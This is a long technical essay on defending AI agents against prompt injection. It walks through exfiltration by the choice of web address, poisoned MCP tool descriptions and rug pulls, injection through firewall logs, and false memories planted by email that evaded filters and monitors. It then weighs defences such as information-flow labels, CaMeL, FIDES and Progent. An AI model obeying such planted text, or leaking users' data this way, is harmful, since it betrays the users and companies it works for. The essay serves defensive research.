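The agent can still reveal private information by its choice of address. Suppose an attacker has two public pages and persuades an agent to open one if the user has a certain illness and the other if not. Neither address contains private data, but the attacker can tell whether the user has the illness by which page the agent requests. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that OpenAI acknowledges this weakness.

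If the attacker has N public addresses and the agent makes k requests in a known order, the agent's choice of addresses can encode any of N^k messages. With 1,024 addresses, three requests can encode about 1.07 billion messages, enough to identify any nine-digit number. Without the rule, a single address could contain that number and much more text. The rule therefore makes long documents slow to steal, but it offers much less protection for short secrets such as a diagnosis or an account number.

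Embrace The Red suggests storing each response for a few minutes, or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session. This would hamper an attacker who has only a few dozen addresses and must reuse them. With 1,024 addresses it would make almost no difference, since three requests to different addresses still allow 1,024 × 1,023 × 1,022 sequences, more than a billion. Limiting the number of requests is more effective because each request multiplies the possibilities. A limit of one would let the attacker distinguish only 1,024 cases, but an agent that can open only one page is not much use for research.

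A good rule also has to cover every product. Embrace The Red reported the original leak to OpenAI in early 2023, and OpenAI added a first check of addresses that December, but its Mac and iPhone apps lacked the check for a while. It was also unclear how the check decided which addresses were safe. Researchers found ways around it, including one they reported in October 2024, according to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. OpenAI now offers a Lockdown Mode for users who want stronger protection, which Willison describes as limiting outgoing requests that could carry sensitive data.

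### Anthropic's rule and its gap

Anthropic takes a different approach with the fetch tool it introduced for developers in September 2025. As Willison describes it, Claude can fetch an address only if that address has already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message, in search results or in a page the tool fetched earlier. Like OpenAI's rule, this stops planted text from making the model add private data to an address it fetches.

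OpenAI's index existed before the conversation, but Anthropic's original rule let an attacker's page add new addresses during it. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had exploited this in the Claude chat app. Paul's page offered the agent a set of links, each leading to a page with more links. The agent gradually revealed the user's name, home city and employer through the links it chose. The leak again came from the agent's choices, but the attacker could generate as many addresses as he needed without waiting for a crawler to find them.

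Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally. It closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it had fetched. This is a considerable loss, because people spend much of their time on the web following links. The table compares what the different rules permit.

| Address | Domain allowlist | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's rule in the chat app after the repair |
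|---|---|---|---|
| The user typed it | Permitted if the domain is listed | Permitted | Permitted |
| It appears only on a page the agent has just read | Permitted if the domain is listed | Permitted if the index contains it | Refused |
| The model composed it from private data | Permitted if the domain is listed | Needs the user's consent, or the agent must look elsewhere | Refused |
| It belongs to an attacker's public page that a search has returned | Refused unless the domain is listed | Permitted if the index contains it | Permitted |

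An ordinary domain list does best in the last row because it can exclude the attacker's site. A company whose agent needs only a few sites should therefore use both kinds of rule. Anthropic lets developers give the fetch tool a list of permitted domains. Willison considers this a much stronger protection, provided that none of the domains can be used to send data out, but he admits that domains meeting this condition are tricky to find.

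He also noticed that the user's messages are not always a safe source of web addresses, because many applications paste outside text into them. If the office agent's harness put the employee's email into the user's message, the fetch tool would treat the link to the receipt as one the user had supplied.

### Binding permission to an account

To prevent thefts like the one from Claude Cowork, a safeguard has to control which account the agent uses as well as which domain it contacts. Vercel's firewall can do this by decrypting requests to destinations the customer has configured, adding or replacing the credential, and encrypting the requests again before sending them on. NVIDIA's OpenShell does something similar for requests to AI models, using a router that removes any credential the agent supplies and inserts the owner's (NVIDIA, *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API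 keys*, 2026).

If Claude Cowork had worked this way, the files would have ended up in the user's own account, out of the attacker's reach, even if the agent had followed the planted instructions. The agent also never holds the real key, so it can't leak it. The drawback is that the firewall has to decrypt the traffic and be configured for the way each service identifies its customers.

Account-bound permission works only where the account determines who can see the data. An agent that uses the company's own GitHub account can still publish a file for everyone to read, and a public form may accept answers without any login. The permission should also specify where the agent can act and what it can do there. Tuttle recommends approving a single storage folder instead of a provider's whole cloud. Vercel's firewall can also restrict a credential by path and request type, so an agent can submit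 results to one part of a service without being able to read the rest.

### Separating reading from writing

GET requests are meant to retrieve data, while POST requests usually submit it. An agent limited to GET requests may still be able to submit data, because the server decides what to do with a request. In Superhuman's case, Google Forms stored the data even though it arrived in a GET request. Navi and colleagues examined a larger incident from 2026, in which agents limited to GET requests used a public German-language wiki as a message board. They could do this because the wiki's software also accepted edits through GET requests.

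The type of request is thus another label that may not match what the request does. Before relying on it, designers should test whether the particular service changes anything when it receives a GET request. For material that rarely changes, such as software manuals, they could instead give the agent a local copy.

### Expiry and review

Agents often need a domain for only part of a task. Tuttle gives the example of a coding agent that needs a package registry while it installs software. The system can open access during the installation and close it before the agent runs any code it has generated. A flaw in the registry, or an attacker's account there, then matters for a few minutes instead of the whole session.

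For entries that stay longer, PromptArmor suggests asking before approval whether other customers can register their own addresses under the domain, whether an attacker could supply a key to his own account or get the agent to submit content to a place he controls, and whether the domain's owner is trustworthy. The answers can change after approval, as they did for Salesforce's domain when its registration lapsed, or when a site that published only its own articles starts accepting uploads. Each entry should therefore have an expiry date and a named person who has to justify renewing it.

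For the document-sharing site, such a review might replace the general approval with read-only access to the company's own folder. Strangers could then no longer place files where the office agent would open them, but the employee still could, because he needs the folder to submit his receipts.

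## Approved tools that return unapproved text

The office agent gets the employee's claim through an email tool, which the company also had to approve. That one approval tends to cover three separate judgements: that the tool's code does what it should, that its description is safe for the model to read, and that the agent can believe or obey what the tool returns. Testing the tool gives the company good evidence about the code but none about the messages, since an email tool that works correctly delivers fraudulent messages just as it delivers genuine ones. The same is true of an issue tracker if customers can file reports in it.

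### Honest tools that deliver strangers' text

In August 2026 the security firm Tenet presented a group of attacks that work through uncompromised tools. *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) describes one that starts with Cloudflare's firewall. When the firewall blocks a suspicious request to a company's website, it copies the request word for word into a log. If an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads the attacker's text as an entry in a security log. The agent may then change the records that determine where the company's web traffic and email go. The attack worked in nine of ten runs against Claude Code with Cloudflare's recommended set-up. Ten runs is a small sample, but the success rate is far higher than attacks achieve against leading models in general injection tests.

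The firewall worked as intended. The agent had permission to read the log and change the records, and the attacker benefited from these permissions without having them, much like the user of Hardy's compiler.

Tenet found similar weaknesses in two services that collect error reports from software. Datadog's customers routinely publish a key meant for the public part of their websites, and anyone who has it can submit a false alert. Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys. At Sentry, the planted report first reached Seer, Sentry's own AI. According to SC Media, Seer included the attacker's proposed fix in its analysis as its own finding, and the coding agent Cursor trusted it. The attacker's text had by then passed through a second approved sender, and this problem grows when agents routinely work for one another.

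Tenet recommends blocking outgoing network access by default and having a person approve every command. The network block would stop an agent from downloading the attacker's software, but it would do little in the Cloudflare case, where the harmful action is changing the company's own settings through a service the agent is supposed to use.

Another program can also gain a user's authority by faking the click that signals approval. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, waited for a click before running one of nine built-in tasks but didn't check whether a person had clicked. Manifold Security, which published the flaw in July 2026, showed that another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This happened silently if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

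### How a tool's description steers the model

Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A server offers the tools, and a client in the application running the model asks the server for a list of them. Each entry contains a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts. The client puts this list into the prompt so that the model can decide which tool to use and how. The model therefore reads a tool's description before the tool runs, and may read it in sessions where it never uses the tool.

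Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated an attack using a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read private files and pass their contents along as an extra argument, and Cursor followed them. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window hid most of the arguments, including a stolen key, so the call looked like simple addition.

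In a second demonstration, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers, one with a trustworthy email tool and one with the adding tool. The adding tool's description now contained an instruction to send all emails to a particular address. Cursor sent them there even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this method shadowing. It works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool, so the user may see only the trusted email tool in use.

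A reviewer who examined the email tool alone would have found nothing wrong with its code or description. Its safety depended on the other text in the prompt. Similarly, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on what other tools the agent has.

### Descriptions that change after approval

The server supplies a tool's description, so whoever runs the server can rewrite it after the user has approved the tool. Invariant Labs warned about this in 2025 and called it a "rug pull".

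In June 2026 Microsoft described how such a change could affect a finance team. The team's agent can read supplier records and send email, and it uses an outside server to validate bank details. The manager responsible has approved this server for production without a separate security review. An update then adds instructions to the tool's description, telling the agent to include a summary of unpaid invoices with its next request. The tool's name and visible summary stay the same. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent reads the invoices with the analyst's permissions and sends them through an approved tool to a server on the allowlist. Microsoft advises companies to review a changed description as strictly as a change to the agent's standing instructions.

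Malicious changes are hard to spot because legitimate ones are so common. PromptArmor tracked connectors that link Claude and ChatGPT to outside services from mid-May to the end of June 2026. During that time, 37% of them changed, rarely with any notice or new request for consent. The study covered 2,517 connectors, which gained 1,686 tools in total, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Connectors Expand Security Risks for Enterprises* (2026). Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24, and some of the new ones were destructive. A company that had approved the connector after reviewing the original eight tools would now have agents using a quite different one.

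The protocol has changed a good deal since Invariant Labs' warning, but it still leaves this decision mostly to the client. Servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive. Clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they trust the server, since a malicious server could label a destructive tool read-only. In practice, according to the Model Context Protocol post, most clients trust any server the user has installed and make no further distinctions.

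In the current version of the protocol, announced on the Model Context Protocol blog in July 2026, servers state how long a client may keep a copy of the tool list, and clients can sign up for notices when the list changes. These features help a client detect a change, but the protocol's *Key Changes* for this version include no requirement to ask the user again.

Clients could still ask for fresh approval on their own. In November 2026, more than a year and a half after the rug-pull warning, *SchemaCaps* (Banerjee, 2026) surveyed eight MCP clients and security scanners to see whether any did so when a tool began to accept a wider range of inputs. Six showed no sign of it, and Banerjee could not tell whether the other two did.

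### Memory as a delayed relay

An agent without long-term memory starts each session afresh, so planted text can affect it only while that text is in the prompt. But many personal agents now keep notes between sessions, which lets them recall details relevant to the current task without carrying everything in the prompt (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026, *When Agents Remember Too Much*). *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which material enters such a memory, and an attacker needs only one successful write for a lasting effect.

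Suppose the employee's email persuades the office agent to save a note saying that the finance department has exempted him from providing receipts. A month later he submits another claim, and the harness loads the note into the prompt without the email. The note looks to the agent like its own record of company policy, and a filter that checks the new claim for planted instructions finds none.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces WhisperBench, a benchmark for this kind of attack. Each of its 108 cases pairs a false memory with a later question that should prompt the agent to use it. The attacker can send only one email, which arrives among ordinary messages through a real mail server. The attack succeeds only if the agent stores the false memory, says nothing in its reply that would alert the user, and then acts on the memory in a new session.

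The researchers trained a small model to write the emails, using 52 of the cases and a simulated agent for practice. They tested it on the other 56. The table gives the share of cases in which all three conditions held, first when the agent checked the mail on a schedule and then when a user asked it to.

| Model | Scheduled check | Check at the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
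| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

All six models are now some way behind the best, and the newest models may well do better. MiniMax's 21.4% is less reassuring than it looks, because the model stored the false memory in 98.2% of those cases but tended to include its reasoning in its replies, which revealed the attack. Zhang and colleagues expect users to find these attacks harder to notice as agents learn to work without such commentary.

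Existing defences did poorly. A filter that inspected each incoming email missed about 92% of the attacks. A monitor that audited everything the agent did missed 93% on OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, and 40% on an agent built with Anthropic's software. Verifying the sender wouldn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues point out that it shows that a domain authorised the message, not whether the agent should remember what the message claims.

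The researchers also tried having the user add a sentence asking the agent to report what it had checked and done. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, the attack's complete success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. But the agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user has to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the entry. Scheduled checks often produce no message for anyone to read.

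It is too early to say how typical these figures are. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that carry over between sessions. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports that the success of such attacks and the survival of the planted text vary substantially between systems, models and attackers' goals. Still, Microsoft (2026) found a growing number of attempts to plant promotional text in assistants' memories, some through "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages.

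To fix this, Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping outside content separate from memory, recording where each entry came from, logging changes, and asking the user to confirm sensitive entries. For example, the office agent could require a person's approval before saving anything from a session in which it has read outside email. This would block the false exemption, but the agent would also be slower to learn useful things from email, such as a supplier's new opening hours.

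### What a low success rate means

WhisperBench also shows how much a measured rate depends on the attacker. The researchers tried five standard handwritten attacks alongside their trained one, and none of the five got a false memory into GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A test using only those five would have made both models look immune.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. The 2.0% success rate against Claude Opus 5 is for attackers allowed 15 tries. If every try had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. For Opus 5, p would then be about 0.13%, and an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once about 13% of the time.

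Real attempts aren't independent. If a few scenarios are easy and the model is immune in the others, the rate may hardly rise after the first several tries. If attackers learn from their failures, it may rise faster than the formula predicts. So a company should ask how the rate changes with the number of tries, and whether the testers adapted their attacks to the model.

Limiting how many messages a stranger can send would help less than one might expect, because the attacker in WhisperBench sent only one, after practising on a simulated agent out of the victim's sight.

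### Pinning and fresh approval

To pin a tool, the client stores a fingerprint of the description the user approved. The fingerprint is a short value computed from the text, and it changes if the text does. If the fingerprint no longer matches, the client stops using the tool until someone approves the new version. Invariant Labs recommended pinning in 2025 and released MCP-Scan, a program that looks for poisoned and altered descriptions.

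The drawback is the number of interruptions. Banerjee compared several rules on 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers by counting how often each would have required an existing tool to be approved again.

| The client asks again when | Requests for approval |
|---|---|
| The update is incompatible with the old inputs | 617 |
| The new version accepts inputs that the old one did not | 645 |
| The input schema changes in any way | 1,197 |
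| The input schema or the description changes in any way | 2,004 |

The strictest rule produces about 51 approval requests per server. Users will probably start approving that many without reading them, as they do with frequent warnings about links.

Asking the user only about incompatible updates is a poor way to save effort. Of 580 compatible changes to input schemas, 412 widened what a tool accepted, and at least 76 added or widened an argument that carries authority, such as a recipient or a file path. Banerjee's rule, in the second row, requires asking the user when a tool's inputs widen but not when they narrow. It therefore takes hardly more effort than the compatibility rule and directs the user's attention to updates that could do harm.

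However, it ignores descriptions, and if the tool already accepted extra text, a changed description alone could cause Microsoft's finance team to lose its invoices. A client could handle this without another interruption by showing the model the approved description until somebody reviews the new one. The tool remains usable in the meantime as long as the old inputs still work.

Pinning also can't detect a server that changes its behavior but keeps the same description, as Banerjee acknowledges. A company that runs the server itself can pin the software version as well. If someone else runs the server, the company has to rely on limiting what the tool receives. Microsoft recommends enabling only the tools an agent needs, which also leaves fewer descriptions in the prompt that could interfere with the email tool.

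### Separate trust for each field of a result

Pinning does not control what a tool returns, and one result often contains text from several authors. In the Cloudflare log, the firewall records when it blocked a request and under which rule, but whoever sent the request wrote its text. A client that gives the whole entry one level of trust will either trust the attacker's text or disregard the firewall's records. The client can instead decide how much to trust each field.

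| Field | Who writes it | What the agent can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Time and rule in a firewall log | The firewall | Establishing that it blocked a request |
| Text of the blocked request | Whoever sent it | Establishing what the sender wrote |
| Sender's address on an email | The sender, unless the mail server has verified it | Finding the employee's record, once verified |
| Subject, body and attachments | The sender | Learning what the sender claims |

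Zhang and colleagues note that mail services typically give the agent the sender's address as it appears in the message, without the technical records that would help show whether it is genuine. The email tool should therefore return the result of the mail server's authenticity check in a separate field.

The client then has to stop text in a low-trust field from steering the agent. Gao and colleagues offer one way to do this, AttnLocate, which uses the model's attention (the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the output) to locate the passage that guided a particular tool call. It then looks up who supplied the passage and flags the call if that provider lacks the authority for it, whether or not the passage looks malicious.

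In tests on planted tool results and poisoned descriptions, AttnLocate caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. If one call in a thousand were an attack, it would raise roughly 70 false alarms for every attack caught. That is too many for a person to review, but perhaps acceptable if each alarm only triggers a second automatic check. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it suits AI providers and companies that run their own models. It also needs an accurate record of who wrote what. If that record lists Cloudflare as the source of the entire log entry, the attacker's text in it gets the same authority as Cloudflare's own.

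A draft proposal for the Model Context Protocol would let servers attach trust labels to individual results. These labels could supply part of this record if they stayed with the data in later steps.

### Returning fixed data types

A tool can avoid much of the problem by returning no free text. In June 2025 the Model Context Protocol added structured tool output, which lets a tool return labelled values instead of prose. A receipt tool could return a numeric amount, a date, and one of ten expense categories. None of these fields can hold an instruction, and the client can reject any value of the wrong type.

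This works only if the types are narrow. A "notes" field that accepts any text is as open to injection as an email, even if the rest of the result is neatly structured. The protocol permits such fields, and its July 2026 version loosened the rules to let structured results contain any value the data format allows. Designers therefore have to choose restrictive types themselves.

If a language model extracts these values from the receipt, planted text may still make it report the wrong amount. That model should have no other tools, so that an attacker can do no more than make it return a wrong value. The office agent would then receive a number it can compare with a limit or with the railway's records, and it would never see the text of the receipt.

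This works better for expense claims than for correspondence. An agent answering a customer's complaint needs to read the complaint, and no list of categories can cover everything a customer might say. For that work, the company can remove the agent's sensitive tools, as the rule David C relays would require, and have it draft a reply for a person to send.

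## Labels that keep the origin of data attached to it

A receipt tool that returns only an amount, a date and a category keeps the employee's text away from the office agent. But the figure of 100 dollars looks the same to the agent whether it came from the employee's upload or from the railway's records. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, keeps track of the difference in three steps:

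1. When a value enters the system, a program gives it an integrity label, which marks how far the company trusts its origin.
2. When a program or model makes a new value out of others, the new value gets the lowest of their labels.
3. Before an action takes effect, a gate compares the labels of its inputs with the minimum that the action requires, and refuses the action if any label is too low.

If z comes from x and y, the second step sets label(z) = min(label(x), label(y)). Summarising or translating a text therefore never raises its label, however many approved tools it passes through.

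Labels can also be more detailed than high and low. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a label that lists everyone who could have written a value. If Alice and Bob can edit one document, and Bob and Carol can edit another, a text made from both gets the label {Alice, Bob, Carol}. Secrecy labels list the people who may read a value, and they shrink when values combine. If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read the other, only Bob may read a text made from both.

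The integrity rules go back to a 1977 report by K. J. Biba. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies two of them to agents. A program that reads data below its own level drops to the level of the data, and no program may change anything above its level. So an agent that has read a stranger's email drops to the stranger's level and can no longer make payments. David C's rule about lowering a model's privileges is much the same. Both of Biba's rules are necessary, because the agent would keep its powers after reading the email if its level didn't drop, and the drop would have no effect if the agent could still change things above its level.

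### The expense claim with labels

Suppose the company requires high labels for everything that goes into a payment. The labels in the expense claim then come out as follows.

| Value | Made from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Email and receipt | The employee's text and upload | Low |
| Office agent's summary of the claim | Email and receipt | Low |
| Company's expense rules | The finance department's text | High |
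| Checking agent's verdict | Summary and expense rules | Low |
| Payee's account, if copied from the email | Email | Low |
| Payee's account, if a program finds it under the verified sender's name | Payroll records | High |
| Proposed payment | Summary, verdict and account | Low |

The gate blocks the payment. The checking agent is a recognised part of the system, but its verdict gets a low label because the employee's claim has a low label. The labels show that every check depends on what the employee said, but not whether he is lying, so the gate would also block payment on an honest claim.

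The company can set a separate minimum level of trust for each part of an action. Costa and colleagues describe a messaging tool that requires a trusted recipient but accepts text from anywhere. For payments, the company could require an account from the payroll records and still allow a remark copied from the email. Planted text then could not redirect the money to a stranger's account.

Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, built a gate called ARM that applies the minimum rule across a whole session. It has five levels of trust. From highest to lowest, they are the operator's instructions, the user's input, output from trusted tools, output from untrusted tools, and tool descriptions. ARM records every call and result in a graph, with links from each result to the calls that used it. To judge a call v, it finds every data item that v depends on, directly or through other calls, and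 computes:

MinTrust(v) = the lowest trust level among those items

By default, ARM refuses a call if the trust level of the data behind it is below that of a trusted tool's output. In one test, an agent read an untrusted email asking for a wire transfer, ran it through a formatting tool, and tried to send the result to the finance department. A simpler gate allowed the call because the text matched the output of an approved tool. ARM traced the text back to the email and refused. Chinaei tested only three scenarios, each designed around something the simpler gate lacked, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it would work in practice.

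### One label for the whole prompt

ARM depends on knowing which data went into each call, but a program outside the model can't observe this directly. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a model can turn low-trust text into an apparently trustworthy argument in its hidden reasoning. The safe assumption is that everything in the prompt has influenced everything the model writes. The whole prompt then gets the lowest trust label of anything in it, and a single email stops the office agent from making payments for the rest of the session.

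Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings where testers can plant attacks. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models. The number of successful attacks fell from 152 without a defence to zero with one label for the whole prompt. But the share of banking tasks that the agent completed when there were no attacks also fell, from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

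### A planner that never reads the email

In 2023, Willison proposed a way around this that uses two models. A planner decides which tools to use but never receives untrusted text. A second model processes the untrusted text and has no tools. A program stores the second model's answers in variables, and the planner refers to the variables by name without receiving their contents.

For example, a user may ask an agent to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planner calls the email tool, and the program puts the messages in a variable. The planner then asks the second model to summarise that variable, and the program puts the summary in a second variable. The planner tells the messaging tool to send the contents of the second variable to the colleague. Text planted in an email can spoil the summary, but it can't change the recipient or add a step, because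 the planner never reads the emails or the summary.

In CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, the planner writes a complete program from the user's request before any untrusted data arrives. A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Whenever the program calls a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policies. According to Narisetty and colleagues' account of the published results, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

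Performance falls much more than average for some kinds of work. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models. CaMeL completed 66.7% and 70.8% of the tasks with its policy checks off, and 37.5% with either model when the checks were on. There are only 16 banking tasks, so the margins of error are wide, but a large drop is plausible. By Costa and colleagues' count, 43.8% of the banking tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what it finds in the data, compared with 5% of workspace tasks. CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it sees the data.

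The reruns also showed that separating the two models isn't enough without labels. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions. In two runs with the checks off, the planner wrote a program that had a branch for every tool and selected among them based on the file's contents. The attacker's text therefore determined what the agent did, even though the planner never received that text.

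### FIDES and answers of limited size

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to handle more of the tasks in which the next step depends on the data. It hides a value in a variable only if showing it would lower the planner's label, so the planner can still read trusted fields such as the date of a transaction. The planner can open the variable if it needs the hidden value, but this lowers the planner's label, and the gate then blocks actions that require a higher one.

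The planner can also limit the second model to a fixed set of answers. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of her emails proposes a meeting. The planner has the second model check the emails for a proposed meeting and return only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the second model extract the details into a variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool. The planner receives one bit from the emails, which is too little to contain an instruction.

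FIDES records an answer's size in its label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted free text. Costa and colleagues left fixed answers out of their evaluation because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so the results below cover only the rest of the design. They show the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Setting | No checks | One label for the whole prompt | FIDES with checks |
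|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse than the simpler design only on travel. Many travel tools accept low labels, so hiding data brought little benefit, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the drop in completed tasks therefore comes from the planner's limited skill and should shrink as models improve. The rest comes from tasks that the policy is meant to block, such as paying a bill according to instructions in an untrusted file.

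### Endorsement

If labels could only fall, the office agent could never pay an expense claim. The company needs endorsement, which is a deliberate, checked step that raises a piece of data's label. Accepting a yes or no from the second model is a limited form of endorsement. With n possible answers, an attacker can pass on at most log2(n) bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten expense categories.

The number of bits doesn't determine how much harm they can do. If the question is whether the company owes an employee 100 dollars, he only needs to control a one-bit answer to get the money.

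Endorsement is safe only if untrusted data cannot influence when it happens. Otherwise a dishonest employee could write an email that persuades the agent to endorse his own claim. Garby and colleagues build this condition into the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Each step of a program has a control label, which is the lowest label of anything that influenced whether the program reached that step. If a step with control label c tries to endorse a value at label t, the value gets the label min(c, t).

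If the company's own program endorses the amount after checking it, the control label is high, so the endorsement raises the amount's label. If text in the email causes the endorsement, the control label is low, so the amount's label stays low. If a model influenced by the email writes code that contains an endorsement, the program runs that step, but the amount's label again stays low.

An attacker can still get around this if someone has endorsed his data earlier. Suppose a program endorses the text of the email, and a model then writes code based on it. The code runs with a high control label, so any endorsement in it takes full effect. To prevent such chains, Garby and colleagues suggest marking every endorsed value and anything derived from it, and refusing to endorse anything already marked.

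Randori, an agent written in this language, completed 75% of the banking tasks with two models and 64.6% with a third, with its label checks always on. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's plan endorsed those contents because the task required it.

Randori's completion rates are about the same as CaMeL's without its checks, but Garby and colleagues chose somewhat looser policies than CaMeL's, which makes Randori look better in the comparison. Even with endorsement disabled, Randori completed 54.2% of the tasks with one model, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its checks on, so the looser policies probably explain part of the difference. Garby and colleagues also acknowledge that nothing in the language stops a planner from endorsing too freely. They prove in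 the proof checker Lean that endorsement can't be used to leak secrets, but whether an endorsed account number is the right one depends on the judgement of whoever endorsed it.

### When a model does the endorsing

A company might let the checking agent endorse claims that comply with the expense rules. But the checking agent forms its verdict by reading the claim, so the verdict has a low label. If the company raises that label, it assumes that the employee's text can't mislead the checking agent, and the labels were supposed to make this assumption unnecessary. Chinaei keeps models out of ARM's decisions for a similar reason. A defence that asks the model under attack to confirm where data came from can fail along with the model.

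A stricter way of reading the claim doesn't solve this. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) let an agent open a separate branch of its work to read untrusted text. The branch can return only an answer in a format that the main agent fixed beforehand, and the system discards everything else the branch read. They note that a compromised branch can still return a false answer in the right format. If the company decides to trust such answers, the format doesn't justify that decision.

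A better endorser would be an ordinary program that retrieves the booking from the railway and compares the passenger's name, the date and the price. If they match, the program can put the railway's price into the payment instead of endorsing the employee's figure. The employee still chooses which booking the program looks up, so the program has to check the name.

Progent, a 2025 privilege-control system by Shi and colleagues, gives a model a part in such decisions. It doesn't use labels, but checks the name and arguments of each tool call against rules. A model writes those rules for each task and can loosen them after reading what the tools return, so untrusted text can influence which calls Progent permits.

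Narisetty and colleagues attacked this weak point in June 2026. They used AgentDojo's standard attack and an adaptive one, which disguised the harmful action as a harmless part of the task so that the model would permit it. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and, in the last row, the share of tasks completed under attack.

| | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
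|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean task success | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. This is encouraging because adaptive attacks have defeated many other defences. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study in which such attacks broke twelve defences based on filters, prompts or training, most of them in more than 90% of attempts. But the agent using Progent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

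The experiment used only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with eight user tasks in each setting and three runs. The workspace results are uninformative because no attack succeeded there even without a defence. The adaptive attack may also have been weak, since its polite disguise probably made the agent less likely to obey. Narisetty and colleagues say that an attack using only permitted actions, or one optimised with access to the model's internals, might still get through. They work for LaunchSafe, which sells security tools based on this approach, so they have an interest in the result.

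### Who assigns the first label

Labels are reliable only if data is labeled correctly when it arrives. If a company labels its users' messages as trusted and a user pastes in a stranger's email, the stranger's text is labeled as trusted too. FIDES and CaMeL also trust tool descriptions, so a poisoned description would reach the planner labeled as trusted. ARM avoids this particular mistake by giving tool descriptions the lowest trust level.

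The published tests mostly leave this problem out. AgentDojo comes without labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a fair test of whether the gate enforces its labels, but a real company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. It would have to label each field based on who can write to it, as with the firewall log and the email in the previous section.

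People will also sometimes forget to label data. In the LLMbda calculus, a value without a label counts as trusted and public, and Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES also treats unlabeled data as trusted. A company that connects a new tool and forgets to label its output would therefore give that output the highest level of trust.

In APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues mark unlabelled data as unknown rather than untrusted. Treating it all as untrusted would be safer, but could make most of a company's existing tools useless. The agent can read and process unknown data as usual. When the data reaches a sensitive action, the gate looks for a registered program that can determine its label, and refuses the action if there is none. Each program can assign labels only up to a set ceiling, which limits the harm a faulty one can do. The company can start with unlabelled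 tools and add labels where refusals cause trouble.

APPA also handles tools that read and send data in one call. In one test case, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. A gate that checks only the data the agent already holds would allow this, since the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA's gate therefore calculates the label that the call would produce and checks it before the call runs. It checks again when the result comes back, in case the tool has returned something unexpected.

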